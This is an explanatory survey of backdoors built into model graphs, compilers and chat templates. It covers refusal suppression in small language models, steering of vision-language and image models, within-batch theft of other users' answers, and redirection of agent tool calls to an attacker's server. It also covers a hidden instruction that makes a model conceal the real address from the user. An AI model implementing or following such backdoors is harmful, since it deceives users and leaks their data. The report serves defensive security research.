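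Tests of the backdoor on Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B used harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. Neither model complied with any of them without the backdoor, but when the backdoor was triggered, Phi-3 complied with 62% and Llama with 70%. Responses took 1.2% longer, or about 5 milliseconds on top of 400, which no user would notice.

The experiment covered only two models, both small by current standards, and about a third of the requests still failed. The paper doesn't give the number of requests or test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. The results show that a few added operations can switch off much of a small model's caution, but they are weak evidence of how well this would work on a large one.

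People who run an open model on their own computer have little need for such a backdoor, because they can remove the model's refusals openly or download an "uncensored" version from a hub. The backdoor is more useful against a company that runs the model for the public. An outsider who knows the trigger could get answers that the company believes its chatbot will refuse to give, and the company's own tests would show a normal, cautious model.

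Schulz and colleagues note that the same mechanism could apply other vectors, including ones that make a model more careful. They also show that an attacker can disguise the added logic as ordinary model operations.

### Steering models that handle images and text

Briglia and colleagues applied the gated formula to vision-language models, which work with pictures and text. They changed the Python code that defines a model, but argue that an attacker could tamper with an exported graph instead.

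They compute s in much the same way as Schulz and colleagues:

s = λ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ_A is the average of the model's internal values over examples of the behaviour the attacker wants, μ_B is the average over ordinary examples, and λ sets the strength. Computing the averages takes very little data. The attack on refusals used 32 pairs of prompts, and the two attacks on how a model judges a picture used 50 images of each kind.

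The examples have to resemble the conditions in which the backdoor will operate. When the researchers computed the refusal vector for LLaVA-1.5 from text alone, it made the model refuse 64.8% of questions about images in one test set. When they paired every prompt with the same plain black image, so that the model was also processing a picture, the refusal rate rose to 98.7%.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result with the trigger present |
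|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless questions about an image | The word "image" | 98.7% and 99.8% of questions in two test sets on LLaVA-1.5, and 100% in both on Qwen3-VL |
| Calling harmful images harmless | The word "image" | 100% of images on both models |
| Identifying other makes of car as a BMW | The word "car" | 99.8% of images on LLaVA-1.5 and 99.1% on Qwen3-VL |
| Adding nudity to generated images | A Cyrillic letter that looks like "o" | From under 1% of images to 19.3% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 46.9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 90.5% on FLUX-1 |
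| Adding violence to generated images | The same letter | From about 0% of images to 27.0%, 52.4% and 91.4% on the same three models |
| Changing the gender of people in image search results | The word "male" or "female" | Women in the top result from 15.2% to 65.1%, or men from 30.8% to 75.9% |

The rows on generated images use ordinary captions from COCO, a large public set of photos with captions. On three other prompt sets, the rates with the trigger ranged from 19.6% to 100%, and FLUX-1 was usually the most affected. Another AI model judged whether each image contained nudity or violence.

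For the question-answering models, Briglia and colleagues report that accuracy without the trigger didn't change, as the formula predicts. With the trigger, the attacker has to get the strength, λ, right for each model. At λ = 1, LLaVA-1.5 called 59.9% of the other cars BMWs. At λ = 2 the figure was 99.8%, and at λ = 4 it was 0%, because the vector had stopped the model from writing an answer at all. The image search attack made results worse even at the best setting. In the male-to-female version, the correct image came first for 11.7% of queries, down from 34.8%, so users might well notice.

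The backdoor's perfect score on harmful images is weak evidence that it changed the model's judgement of them. The researchers asked whether each image was harmful and counted any answer that began with "No" as a success. All the test images were harmful, so a backdoor that simply pushed the model towards the word "No" would score just as well.

The choice of trigger also affects how easily testers can find the backdoor. People often use the word "image" when they ask about images, so a tester who typed a few natural questions would soon run into the strange refusals. The Cyrillic letter will almost never turn up by chance, so someone has to get it into the prompt. The BMW attack needs a common word because the attacker wants ordinary customers to set it off themselves when they ask about a car, but this means testers may set it off too.

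### Reaching into another user's conversation

In all of these attacks, the trigger affects the output only for the input that contains it. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for one person's trigger to affect someone else.

Companies that run models for many users usually process several requests at once, as a batch, to make better use of the hardware. Each request has its own position in the batch. A normal model processes the positions in parallel without mixing them, and the server sends each result back to the right user. But a graph can include an operation that copies numbers from one position to another.

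Suppose that an attacker and a victim happen to be in the same batch. T is 1 if the attacker's request starts with the trigger, and the victim's request plays no part in it. Küchler and colleagues describe three attacks, which fit the same kind of formula as before:

- Get: output_attacker′ = (1 − T)·output_attacker + T·output_victim. The attacker receives a copy of the victim's answer. The victim also receives it, unchanged, and has no reason to suspect anything.
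- Set: output_victim′ = (1 − T)·output_victim + T·output_attacker. The victim receives the answer to the attacker's request in place of their own.
- Steer: h_victim′ = h_victim + s·T. The graph shifts the model's internal values for the victim's request, so the model still writes its own answer to the victim, but with a slant that the attacker chose.

Get and Set work every time the trigger fires because they only copy numbers, but neither can recover what the victim typed. Steer can help with that by making the model repeat the victim's question before it answers. The model sends this output to the victim, so the attacker also needs a way to read it, such as Get.

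The detector uses the key-value cache more simply than ShadowLogic does. The trigger's keys stay in the cache, so the graph can check them again at every step and doesn't need to leave a marker.

Küchler and colleagues built the attacks into an ONNX version of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Together, Get and Set added 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000 and 8 kilobytes to a file of 5.7 gigabytes.

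Steer is less predictable, so the researchers measured it on 100 samples with each of Gemma 2B, Qwen2-VL 2B and Apertus 8B. To get the steering data, they fine-tuned a small part of the model on 100 texts until it gave the response they wanted, then saved the resulting weight change. The graph applies that change only when the trigger is present.

With the best choice of layer, one version made the three models repeat the user's question in 88%, 100% and 99% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for the unmodified models. Another made all three refuse every request. A third made them tell users "We have to report you to the security team" in at least 99% of cases. The choice of layer made a big difference. With a worse layer, the same threat appeared only 3% of the time on Gemma, but an attacker can try every layer in private and publish the version that works.

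The server decides which users share a batch, so targeting a particular person would be difficult for an attacker. Küchler and colleagues think the greater danger is indiscriminate attacks, such as eavesdropping on whoever happens to be in the batch or steering strangers towards a phishing scam. These attacks threaten customers of a hosted service, who didn't choose the model file and can't inspect it. Someone who runs a downloaded model alone on their own computer isn't at risk from them, because nobody else is in the batch.

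## Does a graph backdoor survive fine-tuning, retraining and conversion?

After downloading a model, people may fine-tune it on their own examples, convert it to another format, or keep only its design and retrain it from random weights. Fine-tuning and retraining change the weights but normally keep the operations, so a graph backdoor can survive both. Conversion usually preserves the backdoor if it copies the whole graph, but not if the user moves only the weights into a clean graph.

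### Why training may not remove a backdoor

Training compares a model's output with the correct answer and adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Retraining the loan model on a bank's own customer data would probably change the weights 0.3, −0.2 and 5. But the 66.6 in the added comparison and the 100 in the added branch are constants, so training would not normally change them.

The bank's software may treat those constants as weights too. Langford and colleagues avoid this problem with detectors that calculate the numbers they need instead of storing them as constants. For example, subtracting an input from itself always gives 0, applying the sigmoid function to 0 gives 0.5, and adding 0.5 to itself gives 1.

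Even if the bank's training data includes some customers with a debt of exactly 66.6, along with their correct scores, training can't fix the model's errors on them. In score′ = (1 − T)·score + T·100, the output is 100 whenever T is 1, whatever the weights are. A small change to a weight doesn't change the error on these customers, so their data provides no information about how to adjust the weights. Langford and colleagues make the same argument about a backdoor that multiplies all of a classifier's outputs by 1 − T. When the trigger is present, the outputs are zero for any weights, so the network learns nothing from the example.

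### When training can cancel a backdoor

The argument is weaker for h′ = h + s·T, because the layers after the added path are trainable. Suppose the path adds 3 to some internal value whenever a photo contains a white patch, and many of the user's training photos contain one. Training will reduce the mistakes this causes on those photos. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that, with some of their designs, the network could learn to compute the same function as the backdoor and subtract it.

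This can only happen if the detector responds to something in the training data, so a rare trigger protects the backdoor from training as well as from testers. The attacker's safest design has a detector that reads the input directly and a path to the output that bypasses every trainable layer. Bober-Irizar and colleagues relax the second condition in the published version of their paper, because a path that ends a few layers before the output still works if ordinary images seldom activate it.

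They also tried to find backdoored designs with an automated search instead of building them by hand. The resulting backdoors had too little effect to matter, and fine-tuning removed them within a few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The only ones that survived had triggers that can't occur in a normal image, such as negative pixel values.

A user can defend against a graph backdoor by adding trainable layers to the model. Langford and colleagues put one small trainable layer before a backdoored image classifier and another after it. The first layer alters the pixels before they reach the detector, so the attacker's pattern no longer matches. They report that this disrupted their backdoors with only a minor loss of accuracy. However, the backdoor remains in the model, and a different, unknown pattern could trigger it.

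### The 2022 tests

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their checkerboard backdoor with two weight backdoors. In one, BadNets, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them the wrong labels. In the other, which they call "Handcrafted", the attacker edits the weights of a finished model directly. They tested all three on a model used as downloaded, a fine-tuned model and a model retrained from scratch.

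| Backdoor | Used as downloaded: accuracy without and with the trigger | After fine-tuning on Belgian traffic signs | After retraining on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% and 77.8% | – | – |
| BadNets | 81.2% and 10.1% | Faded gradually | Gone |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% and 19.6% | Gone after one epoch | Gone |
| Checkerboard graph backdoor | 80.2% and 10.0% | Still worked | Still worked |

In the first test, on CIFAR-10, BadNets did as well as the graph backdoor, so an attacker gains little from tampering with the graph if the targeted users all run the file unchanged.

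In the second test, the attacker published a model trained on 19,829 images of German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned it on 3,158 images of Belgian ones. Both sets contained the same ten kinds of sign. Bober-Irizar and colleagues published these results as graphs, without exact percentages. The checkerboard model's accuracy on triggered images varied slightly during fine-tuning. This is because the backdoor forces every triggered image into a single category, which depends on the current weights, and some signs are more common than others.

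For the third test, the researchers trained the three backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and confirmed that each backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. They then replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the models to recognise 12 celebrities, repeating this 50 times. The trigger had no more effect on the two models that had contained weight backdoors than on a clean model. It cut the graph-backdoored model's accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing. In the published examples, that model identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. On faces without one, it was somewhat less accurate than a clean model.

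The weight backdoors were certain to fail the third test because the researchers had deleted the weights that contained them. The graph backdoor's success is more informative, because it worked with weights the attacker had never seen, on a task unrelated to the original one. The graph backdoor also clearly lasted longer in the fine-tuning test, which is a fairer comparison.

The published 2023 version adds a variant that forces the model to give an answer the attacker chooses. It connects the detector to a single output. After retraining from scratch, it succeeded every time, whichever category the researchers picked. They note that the unusual output layer is much easier to spot.

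### A retraining figure that is hard to trace

According to a 2025 survey by Childress and colleagues, Langford and colleagues retrained a backdoored model from scratch on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos. The backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while the success rate of a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%.

The February 2024 version of Langford and colleagues' paper contains neither number and doesn't describe any retraining on ImageNet. The figures may come from the version they published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, but they are poor evidence until someone traces them.

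The 2024 version does support the general claim, though on small images. Langford and colleagues built twelve backdoors into model definitions before training from random weights on CIFAR-10, as a user who discards the attacker's weights would. All twelve worked every time. In a separate comparison that repeated the 2022 setup, one of their designs matched a clean model's 81.4% accuracy on ordinary images but fell to 10.0% with the trigger.

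### HiddenLayer's fine-tuning experiment

In *Persistent Backdoors*, a post for HiddenLayer, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) report a similar test on a small network that decides whether a security camera's image contains a person. They gave ChatGPT the network's Python definition and asked it to add a backdoor. The code it wrote checks for a red square, two pixels wide, in the top left corner of the image. If the square is there, it replaces the model's two scores with 100 for "no person" and −100 for "person".

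For comparison, they planted a weight backdoor by fine-tuning the original model on altered data. They added a red square to 30% of the images of people and labelled those images as containing nobody. Then they fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean data, as a customer might.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Backdoor success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
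| Graph backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor, after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Weight backdoor, after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

Fine-tuning seems to have removed the weight backdoor completely. The backdoor's success rate fell by more than half, to 35.68%, and the original model, which has no backdoor, scores 36.16% on the same measure, presumably because it often misses people anyway. Ring and Divyanshu treat the backdoor as only partly removed, writing that longer training would weaken it further.

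The experiment is weak evidence that graph backdoors are unusually tough. The weight backdoor was crude and lowered the model's accuracy by nine percentage points, so a more careful attacker might have made one that lasted longer. The graph backdoor couldn't have failed, because its code outputs 100 and −100 whatever the weights are. The test confirms that the code does what it appears to do and that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

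### What about language models?

Ring and Divyanshu conclude in general terms that ShadowLogic backdoors survive further fine-tuning. In the later ShadowLogic paper from the same company, Schulz and colleagues didn't fine-tune their language models after adding the backdoor, and they say only that it is "plausible" that it would persist. They also cite Ring and Divyanshu's post for the claim that graph backdoors survive pruning (removing the less important parts of a network), but the post describes no pruning experiment.

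Miah and Bi report that their backdoor survives fine-tuning and retraining in language models, but these were small models that sort texts into categories. The trigger cut the accuracy of BERT, one of these models, from 92.6% to 23.6% at recognising emotions and from 90.9% to 60.9% at judging whether film reviews were positive. The second drop is smaller partly because a model that guesses between two answers is still right half the time. Their backdoor adds strong random noise, which should disrupt the model almost regardless of its weights. Later layers would also struggle to learn to subtract noise that is different every time.

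The ShadowLogic attack on refusals depends much more on the weights. Its detector should keep working as long as the tokenizer stays the same, but the stored direction that suppresses refusals came from one model. That direction might still roughly match the model after light fine-tuning. After retraining from scratch, there would be no reason to expect it to relate to refusals. The trigger would still fire, but it might produce nonsense or have no useful effect. A backdoor that replaces the logits with those of a fixed sentence doesn't have this weakness.

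### Converting the whole graph

Developers often train a model in PyTorch, export it to ONNX and then convert it again for the hardware that will run it. Ring and Divyanshu's backdoor still worked after export to ONNX and after conversion to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for running models quickly on its chips.

A correct converter should preserve a graph backdoor, because the converted graph is meant to give the same outputs as the original and the backdoor's added operations help determine those outputs. An optimiser can delete operations that never affect the result, but a trigger check affects it for some inputs.

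A conversion can still break a backdoor by accident. Langford and colleagues note that the original checkerboard design used operations that ONNX didn't support. Rounding can also change the trigger. If someone converted the loan model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a customer's debt of 66.6 and the stored 66.6 would both round to 66.625. That debt would still trigger the backdoor, but so would any other debt between about 66.594 and 66.656.

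Comparing a model's outputs before and after conversion does not help find a backdoor that was there from the start, because both versions contain it. Conversions without tampering can also change outputs. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of ONNX's own optimiser on more than 500 models, where accuracy changed for nearly 30% of the classifiers.

### Keeping only the weights

A user can avoid a graph backdoor by loading only the downloaded weights into a model definition from a trusted source. In the loan example, this means putting 0.3, −0.2 and 5 into a newly built graph with the original MatMul, Add and If. The new graph has no comparison with 66.6, so it doesn't contain the backdoor. Something similar happens when Hugging Face's Transformers library loads a safetensors file using its own code for the model.

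Langford and colleagues found that weights trained with a perfect detector match those of a clean model. This indirectly supports the remedy, because a clean graph should then run those weights with no loss of accuracy. If the detector responds faintly to ordinary inputs, the weights will have adapted to those responses during training and the match will be less exact, so the rebuilt model might need a little fine-tuning.

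The trusted definition has to come from outside the suspicious download, because using the Python file in the same repository would bring the backdoor back. For a well-known model, the developer's official code will usually do, but a custom design may exist only in the suspicious repository. Even standard models have several versions. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet-18 in PyTorch's model hub differs from the one in the original paper and from a popular community version, so weights made for one may not work properly in another. Exporting to ONNX can also rename or combine weights, which the user then has to match up by hand. It is easier to download the original developer's weights, if they are available.

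This remedy removes only added or rewired operations. A backdoor in the weights carries over to the new graph, and a malicious chat template remains a problem if the user keeps it.

### A compiler that adds the backdoor

A compiler can add a backdoor to a model whose graph and weights are clean. Many developers use one to translate the graph into instructions for a particular chip before running the model. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified a popular compiler called TVM so that it adds a backdoor to every model it compiles. The added code checks the input for a trigger and uses multiplication to switch between the normal output and the attacker's.

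One trigger is the spacing of the word "and" in a text. The example uses seven gaps of up to nine tokens each, which allows 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns. The chosen pattern didn't occur in Wikipedia. When the "and"s were in the right places, a model that detects harmful content failed to flag a text about blowing up buses. For images, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with colour changes too small for a person to notice. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, so a tester can't find the right one by trying them all.

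The backdoor worked every time on both images and text, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. JPEG compression or random noise could destroy this version of the image trigger, but Clifford and colleagues expect that an attacker could design a more robust one.

This backdoor doesn't exist until the compiler runs, so checking the training data, the weights or the original graph can't reveal it. Retraining the model or moving its weights into a trusted definition doesn't help if the user compiles it again with the same compiler. A user who still has the clean model file can compile it with a trustworthy compiler, but someone who downloaded only the compiled program can't.

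Clifford and colleagues also looked for the backdoor in a compiled copy of BERT. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. Three new functions had revealing names, but an attacker who distributes the compiled program could remove those names, and 114 other functions also lacked meaningful names.

The attack requires more access than uploading a model to a hub. The attacker has to distribute a compiled model, get people to install a compromised compiler, or slip malicious code into a real compiler project, perhaps as support for a new chip. Compiling each layer separately would make the attack harder, because the compiler would never handle the model's input and output together, but a compromised compiler could still make each layer pass the trigger to the next. For safety-critical uses, Clifford and colleagues advise against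 precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders can't verify.

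## How could a graph backdoor change an agent's tool calls?

An agent's software carries out the model's tool calls, so an attacker who controls a few tokens of a call controls an action. With a backdoored chatbot, someone still has to read the bad answer and act on it. In January 2026 HiddenLayer demonstrated a graph backdoor that rewrote web addresses inside the tool calls of a small Microsoft model, while the model's replies to the user looked normal.

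### Why agents raise the stakes

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, points out that tool calls run with the privileges of the program that executes them, which are often the user's own. If the user can delete a project or read a file of passwords, the agent probably can too, and so can anyone who controls what its model writes.

The attacker needs to control only a handful of tokens, because a command that short can download a script from the attacker's server and run it (Zeng, Severi et al., *Lazare, veni foras*, 2026). The script can be any length and can copy any source code, keys or access tokens that the agent can read. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two widely used open-source agent programs, give agents access to the command line, the network and the user's credentials by default. Zeng and colleagues write that, with these permissions,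 one malicious tool call gives the attacker roughly the same access as logging in remotely as the user.

The user may never see the tool call, because an agent can work unattended for hours and many users read only its final reply. In one example from Syros and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to find leftover to-do notes. The agent runs the attacker's command alongside the search, and its reply mentions only the notes.

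Checking whether the agent has permission to use a tool may not help either. Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that agents can cause harm by combining actions that are each authorised. An agent that is allowed to fetch web pages stays within its permissions when it fetches one through an attacker's server.

### The HiddenLayer demonstration

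*Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes its target as an ONNX version of Phi-4 with 32 attention layers and a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives the same figures for Phi-4-Mini and for a multimodal model built on it, so the target was probably one of these two rather than the larger Phi-4. Microsoft publishes ONNX files for Phi-4-Mini (*Phi-4-mini-instruct-onnx*), so an attacker could start from a finished graph.

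Suppose that a user asks the agent to fetch example.com. The backdoor goes through four states:

1. While the model writes ordinary text, the added operations leave the logits alone. They check each new token for the marker that opens a tool call, and when they find it they make a note in the key-value cache.
2. Inside the call, they check which token has the highest logit, since that is the one the model is about to write. If it is the punctuation that follows "https" in a web address, they make a second note in the cache.
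3. From the next run on, they override the model's choice and force the attacker's server address into the call, one token per run. A counter in the cache keeps track of which token comes next.
4. After the last of these tokens, they clear the second note and stop interfering. The model then writes "example.com" and finishes the call by itself.

The finished call goes to the attacker's server with example.com as a parameter. The server fetches the real page, keeps a record and sends the page back to the agent.

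HiddenLayer's earlier demonstration on Phi-3 also forced tokens one at a time and used the cache to keep count, but it could only produce a fixed sentence. In the new version, the attacker fixes only the middle of the address and the model supplies the rest, so the attacker doesn't have to know which page the user will want. The model also writes the tool's name and the surrounding punctuation, which keeps the call in the right format.

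The last state is less certain than the third. The forced tokens will appear regardless of what the model would have written, but the model then has to continue from a strange, half-finished address. It will most likely continue with "example.com", because the user's request is still in the conversation. It could also write a different address or end the call too early, and then the user might get an error.

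Nobody has to slip a secret word into the prompt, so a filter that searches prompts for suspicious text would find nothing wrong with a request to fetch a web page. (A tester could set off the backdoor just as easily, by asking for any page and checking where the request went.)

### How one score makes a token certain

To force a token, the backdoor only has to raise its logit. Suppose that the model has just written the start of a web address and that its vocabulary contains only three tokens:

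| Token | Original logit | Original probability | Logit after the override | Probability after the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "example" | 6 | 87.6% | 6 | Under 0.0001% |
| "news" | 4 | 11.8% | 4 | Under 0.0001% |
| "proxy" | 1 | 0.6% | 20 | Over 99.9999% |

The override doesn't change the logits of "example" and "news". Their probabilities fall to nearly zero because *e* to the power of 20 is about 485 million, while *e* raised to their own logits is about 403 for "example" and 55 for "news".

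A real vocabulary needs a wider margin, because the small probabilities of many tokens add up. If each of the other 200,063 tokens in Phi-4-Mini's vocabulary had a logit of 6, a logit of 20 would give "proxy" a probability of only about 86%. Divyanshu's backdoor uses a logit of 10,000. A competing token with a logit of 6 has a probability with more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point, which a computer rounds to zero.

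The usual settings for making a model's output more or less random wouldn't change this. ONNX Runtime's library for language models applies these settings after the graph has produced its logits. The "temperature" setting, for example, divides every logit by the same number. At a temperature of 2, the 10,000 becomes 5,000 and the 6 becomes 3, so the forced token still has the highest score. Developers can also add their own scoring rules at this stage, and a rule that excluded the forced token would defeat the override.

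### What the user sees and what runs

Each party to the request sees something different:

| Party | What it receives |
|---|---|
| User | A reply that names example.com and gives the page's content |
| Program that runs the tool | A call to the attacker's server, with example.com as a parameter |
| Attacker's server | The agent's request and the website's full response |
| example.com | A request for a page, coming from the attacker's server |

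The backdoor doesn't alter the reply, which looks normal because the page is real and the model is answering the user's question. However, the model reads the altered call as part of the conversation before it replies, so it could mention the attacker's address.

A second demonstration dealt with this risk. The user asked the agent to fetch example.com and show the address it had actually fetched. This time, the attacker's server added a hidden instruction to the page that told the model not to reveal the real address. The model obeyed and told the user it had fetched example.com. Divyanshu doesn't report how the model answered the same question without the hidden instruction, so the graph backdoor might not be able to hide the real address by itself.

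The second demonstration also weakens Divyanshu's claim that the attack bypasses prompt-injection defences and content filters "entirely". Prompt injection means hiding instructions for a model in text that it will read. The backdoor needs no malicious input to activate, but the instruction in the returned page is an ordinary prompt injection, and a filter that checks tool results might catch it. Divyanshu reports no test against any filter. Such tests are often missing from work on agents. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources in *Agents of Chaos* and found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. Someone had directly assessed the safeguard against that attack in only 278 of those cases.

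A user who could see the tool call would have a good chance of noticing the strange address. HiddenLayer displayed the call in its video for illustration, but Divyanshu says that products typically hide these arguments. Coding agents hide them less often in a manual mode, where a person can step in between actions. Even there, the user would have to read the whole address, because it ends with the one they asked for.

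### What the attacker gains

At a minimum, the attacker gets a log of the address, parameters and response for each of the agent's fetch requests. Over several weeks, the log could show which outside services a company relies on and when it uses them.

Encryption doesn't prevent this. HTTPS protects a request on its way to the server named in the address, and the altered call contains the address of the attacker's server. The tool makes a properly encrypted connection to that server, which can read everything it receives.

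Some web addresses work as passwords. Divyanshu's examples are a presigned link to a file in Amazon's S3 storage, which contains temporary credentials, and a Slack webhook address, which lets anyone who has it post messages to a channel. If an agent used either in a tool call, the attacker would receive the credential as part of the address.

Other services expect a key in a header, a separate part of the request that the tool usually fills in. Divyanshu says that these keys would pass through the attacker's server too. That depends on how the developer wrote the tool. A tool that attaches the same key to every request would send it to the attacker, but one that sends each key only to the service it belongs to would not. The demonstration fetched a public page that needs no key, so it doesn't show how often the attacker would get one.

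The attacker can also change what the server returns to the agent. The server could alter a price or a bank account number on a page, or send the agent to a phishing site. It could add instructions, as in the second demonstration, and these could go beyond telling the model to keep quiet. A model that follows them might make further tool calls chosen by the attacker, including calls to tools unrelated to the web. The backdoor would then let the attacker send the agent new instructions without publishing a new model file.

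The attack would work less well on a company's internal services. Divyanshu says the attacker could map internal addresses over time, and the server would indeed log each one the agent tried to reach. But a server on the public internet normally can't connect to a company's private network, so it couldn't return the page. The agent would get an error every time, and someone would probably investigate.

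### What has to be true for the attack to work

This backdoor requires a model file that stores a computational graph. Whether a Phi-4-Mini file does depends on which copy the developer runs. Foundry Local, Microsoft's software for running models on a user's own computer, requires the ONNX format, which stores a graph, according to Microsoft (2025). But *Building AI Agents on edge devices using Ollama + Phi-4-mini Function Calling* (kinfey, 2025), a tutorial on Microsoft's site, shows how to build an agent from the same model with Ollama. Ollama commonly runs GGUF files, which can't hold this backdoor because they don't store a graph.

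The tokenizer also has to match the one the attacker used, because the backdoor stores the server address and the tool-call marker as integers. With a different tokenizer, those integers would stand for other text, so the backdoor might never start or might write nonsense into the call. This is a small obstacle for an attacker who publishes the whole model, because the tokenizer usually comes in the same download.

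The cache is more of a constraint, because its layout varies. ONNX Runtime's *Configuration reference* gives an example in which keys and values enter the graph as separate, named inputs. According to Mintlify's *kv cache*, a documentation page on the same software, other models combine them in a single block of numbers, and some hardware manages the cache internally. An attacker can look up the layout of a particular file, but the same edit might not work in another export of the same model. Microsoft's separate files for ordinary processors and graphics chips could therefore each need their own version of the edit.

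The backdoor works only if the agent has a tool that takes a full web address. Microsoft's *Function Tools (Tool Calling)*, an example for Phi-4-mini, uses a tool that takes a city name and returns the weather. The backdoor would never start there, because the model never writes a web address. It would also fail with a tool that accepts "example.com" without "https".

Finally, the attack works only if the program that runs the tool accepts whatever address the model writes. A developer who lets the tool contact only a short list of approved sites would block the altered call, even if the model was certain to write it.

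### How strong is the evidence?

HiddenLayer's evidence is a video, screenshots and server logs from a few requests. These show that the attack can work, but Divyanshu doesn't report how often the backdoor succeeds in redirecting requests. Schulz and colleagues did report success rates for their earlier attack on refusals.

Divyanshu also gives no figures for how well the altered model performs ordinary tasks. The backdoor overwrites a few numbers in the cache that the attention layers read, so unlike a backdoor that adds s·T(x), it could change the model's answers even when it isn't redirecting a request. The effect may be too small to notice, but someone would have to measure it to know.

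HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in the result because it sells ModelScanner, which is shown detecting the backdoor in the post. The company also advises organisations there to inspect graphs before they use a public model. Its commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the post's broadest claims, but not to doubt that the demonstration took place.

Independent work supports most of the mechanism. Küchler and colleagues also kept an ONNX backdoor active through the key-value cache, and Briglia and colleagues steered several generative models, though none of their tasks involved tool calls. Overriding a logit is simple arithmetic, so it hardly needs an experiment. The model's behavior around the override is untested, including how often it completes the address correctly and how often its reply exposes the attacker.

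Nobody outside HiddenLayer seems to have published a replication or rebuttal in the ten months since the post appeared. Academic surveys may be slow to include it. Chu's survey of 116 papers, for example, used a search method that leaves out most security companies' advisories and reports.

The post claims that the technique works on "all tool-calling models that contain computational graphs", though the version it demonstrates is for ONNX variants of Phi-4. The claim is reasonable in principle, because anyone who can edit a graph that produces logits can add operations that override them. But each model has its own tool-call markers, tokenizer and cache layout, so an attacker would have to adapt and retest the backdoor for each one. Divyanshu also says that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, but cites HiddenLayer's earlier research rather than a test of this model. Fine-tuning shouldn't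 stop the override, but it could teach the model to write tool calls in a new format, without the marker that the backdoor detects.

Experiments with weight backdoors show how much such differences can matter. Syros and colleagues used examples from the coding agent Claude Code to train two small models to write a malicious command in response to a trigger. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with one model and 91% with the other in Claude Code. In Codex, which expects commands in a different form, the rates for the same models fell to 37.3% and 63%. *Lazare, veni foras* describes a difference that could cause similar trouble, since one agent program accepts a command as a block of code and another only as a list of keystrokes. HiddenLayer's backdoor may work better across programs because the model writes most of the call itself, but Divyanshu doesn't report testing it in more than one.

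## Can a chat template or altered weights do the same?

A GGUF file can't hold HiddenLayer's tool-call backdoor, but it contains weights and usually a chat template, and an attacker can use either to change what an agent does. These methods have often worked in experiments, though they give the attacker less exact control than a graph backdoor, which can overwrite a logit and make a token practically certain. A chat template can only give the model an instruction, which it might not follow, and altered weights only make the attacker's text more likely.

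### A hidden instruction in the chat template

In the attack that Fogel and colleagues designed, the altered template checks whether the user's latest message contains a certain phrase:

- If the phrase is there, the template puts the attacker's instruction at the start of the prompt, in the system part, ahead of any instructions from the application's developer.
- If the phrase isn't there, the template produces exactly the same text as the original one.

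As with a graph backdoor, a tester who never uses the trigger will find nothing.

The attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims already use, such as "please answer precisely" for people who ask factual questions. One template can hold several phrases, each with its own instruction, so the same file could target shoppers and programmers in different ways. The instruction tends to work because developers train chat models to give the system prompt more authority than the user's messages.

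### Eighteen models under four conditions

To measure the effect, Fogel and colleagues gave 18 models factual questions from SQuAD, a public set of questions and answers. The models came from seven families and had between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. Each answered 500 questions with the original template and 500 with the altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase. Testing the original template with the phrase was an important control, because asking a model to be precise might change its accuracy even without a backdoor.

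When the phrase activated the altered template, the model received a hidden instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers in a confident tone. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. In the two controls, which used only the phrase or only the altered template, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were easy to believe. One model named Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*.

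Larger models usually followed the backdoor's instructions more reliably. With the trigger, accuracy fell from 19.2% for the smallest Llama model to 0.2% for the largest, and from 17.2% to 2.0% for the Qwen 2.5 models. The main exception was Qwen3-4B, which still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit, though they don't claim to have shown a causal link.

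In another test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in answers. No model did so without the trigger. With the trigger, the address appeared as a plain link in about 90% of answers, inside an invisible HTML comment in 81%, and in encoded form in 67%.

The choice of runtime made little difference. Fogel and colleagues repeated the accuracy test on three models with four runtimes, and accuracy with the trigger was between 2% and 10% every time. Each runtime executes the template in the file, so each produces the same poisoned prompt.

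### Results on two agent benchmarks

Fogel and colleagues then tested three models as agents on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. In AgentDojo, an agent does banking, office, Slack and travel tasks while an attacker tries to make it do something else. Agent Security Bench gives an agent a set of legitimate tools and one that belongs to the attacker. The attacker's instruction in AgentDojo normally arrives in an email or a web page, but in this test the chat template supplied it. The trigger was the phrase "Please complete this task carefully".

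| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template without trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
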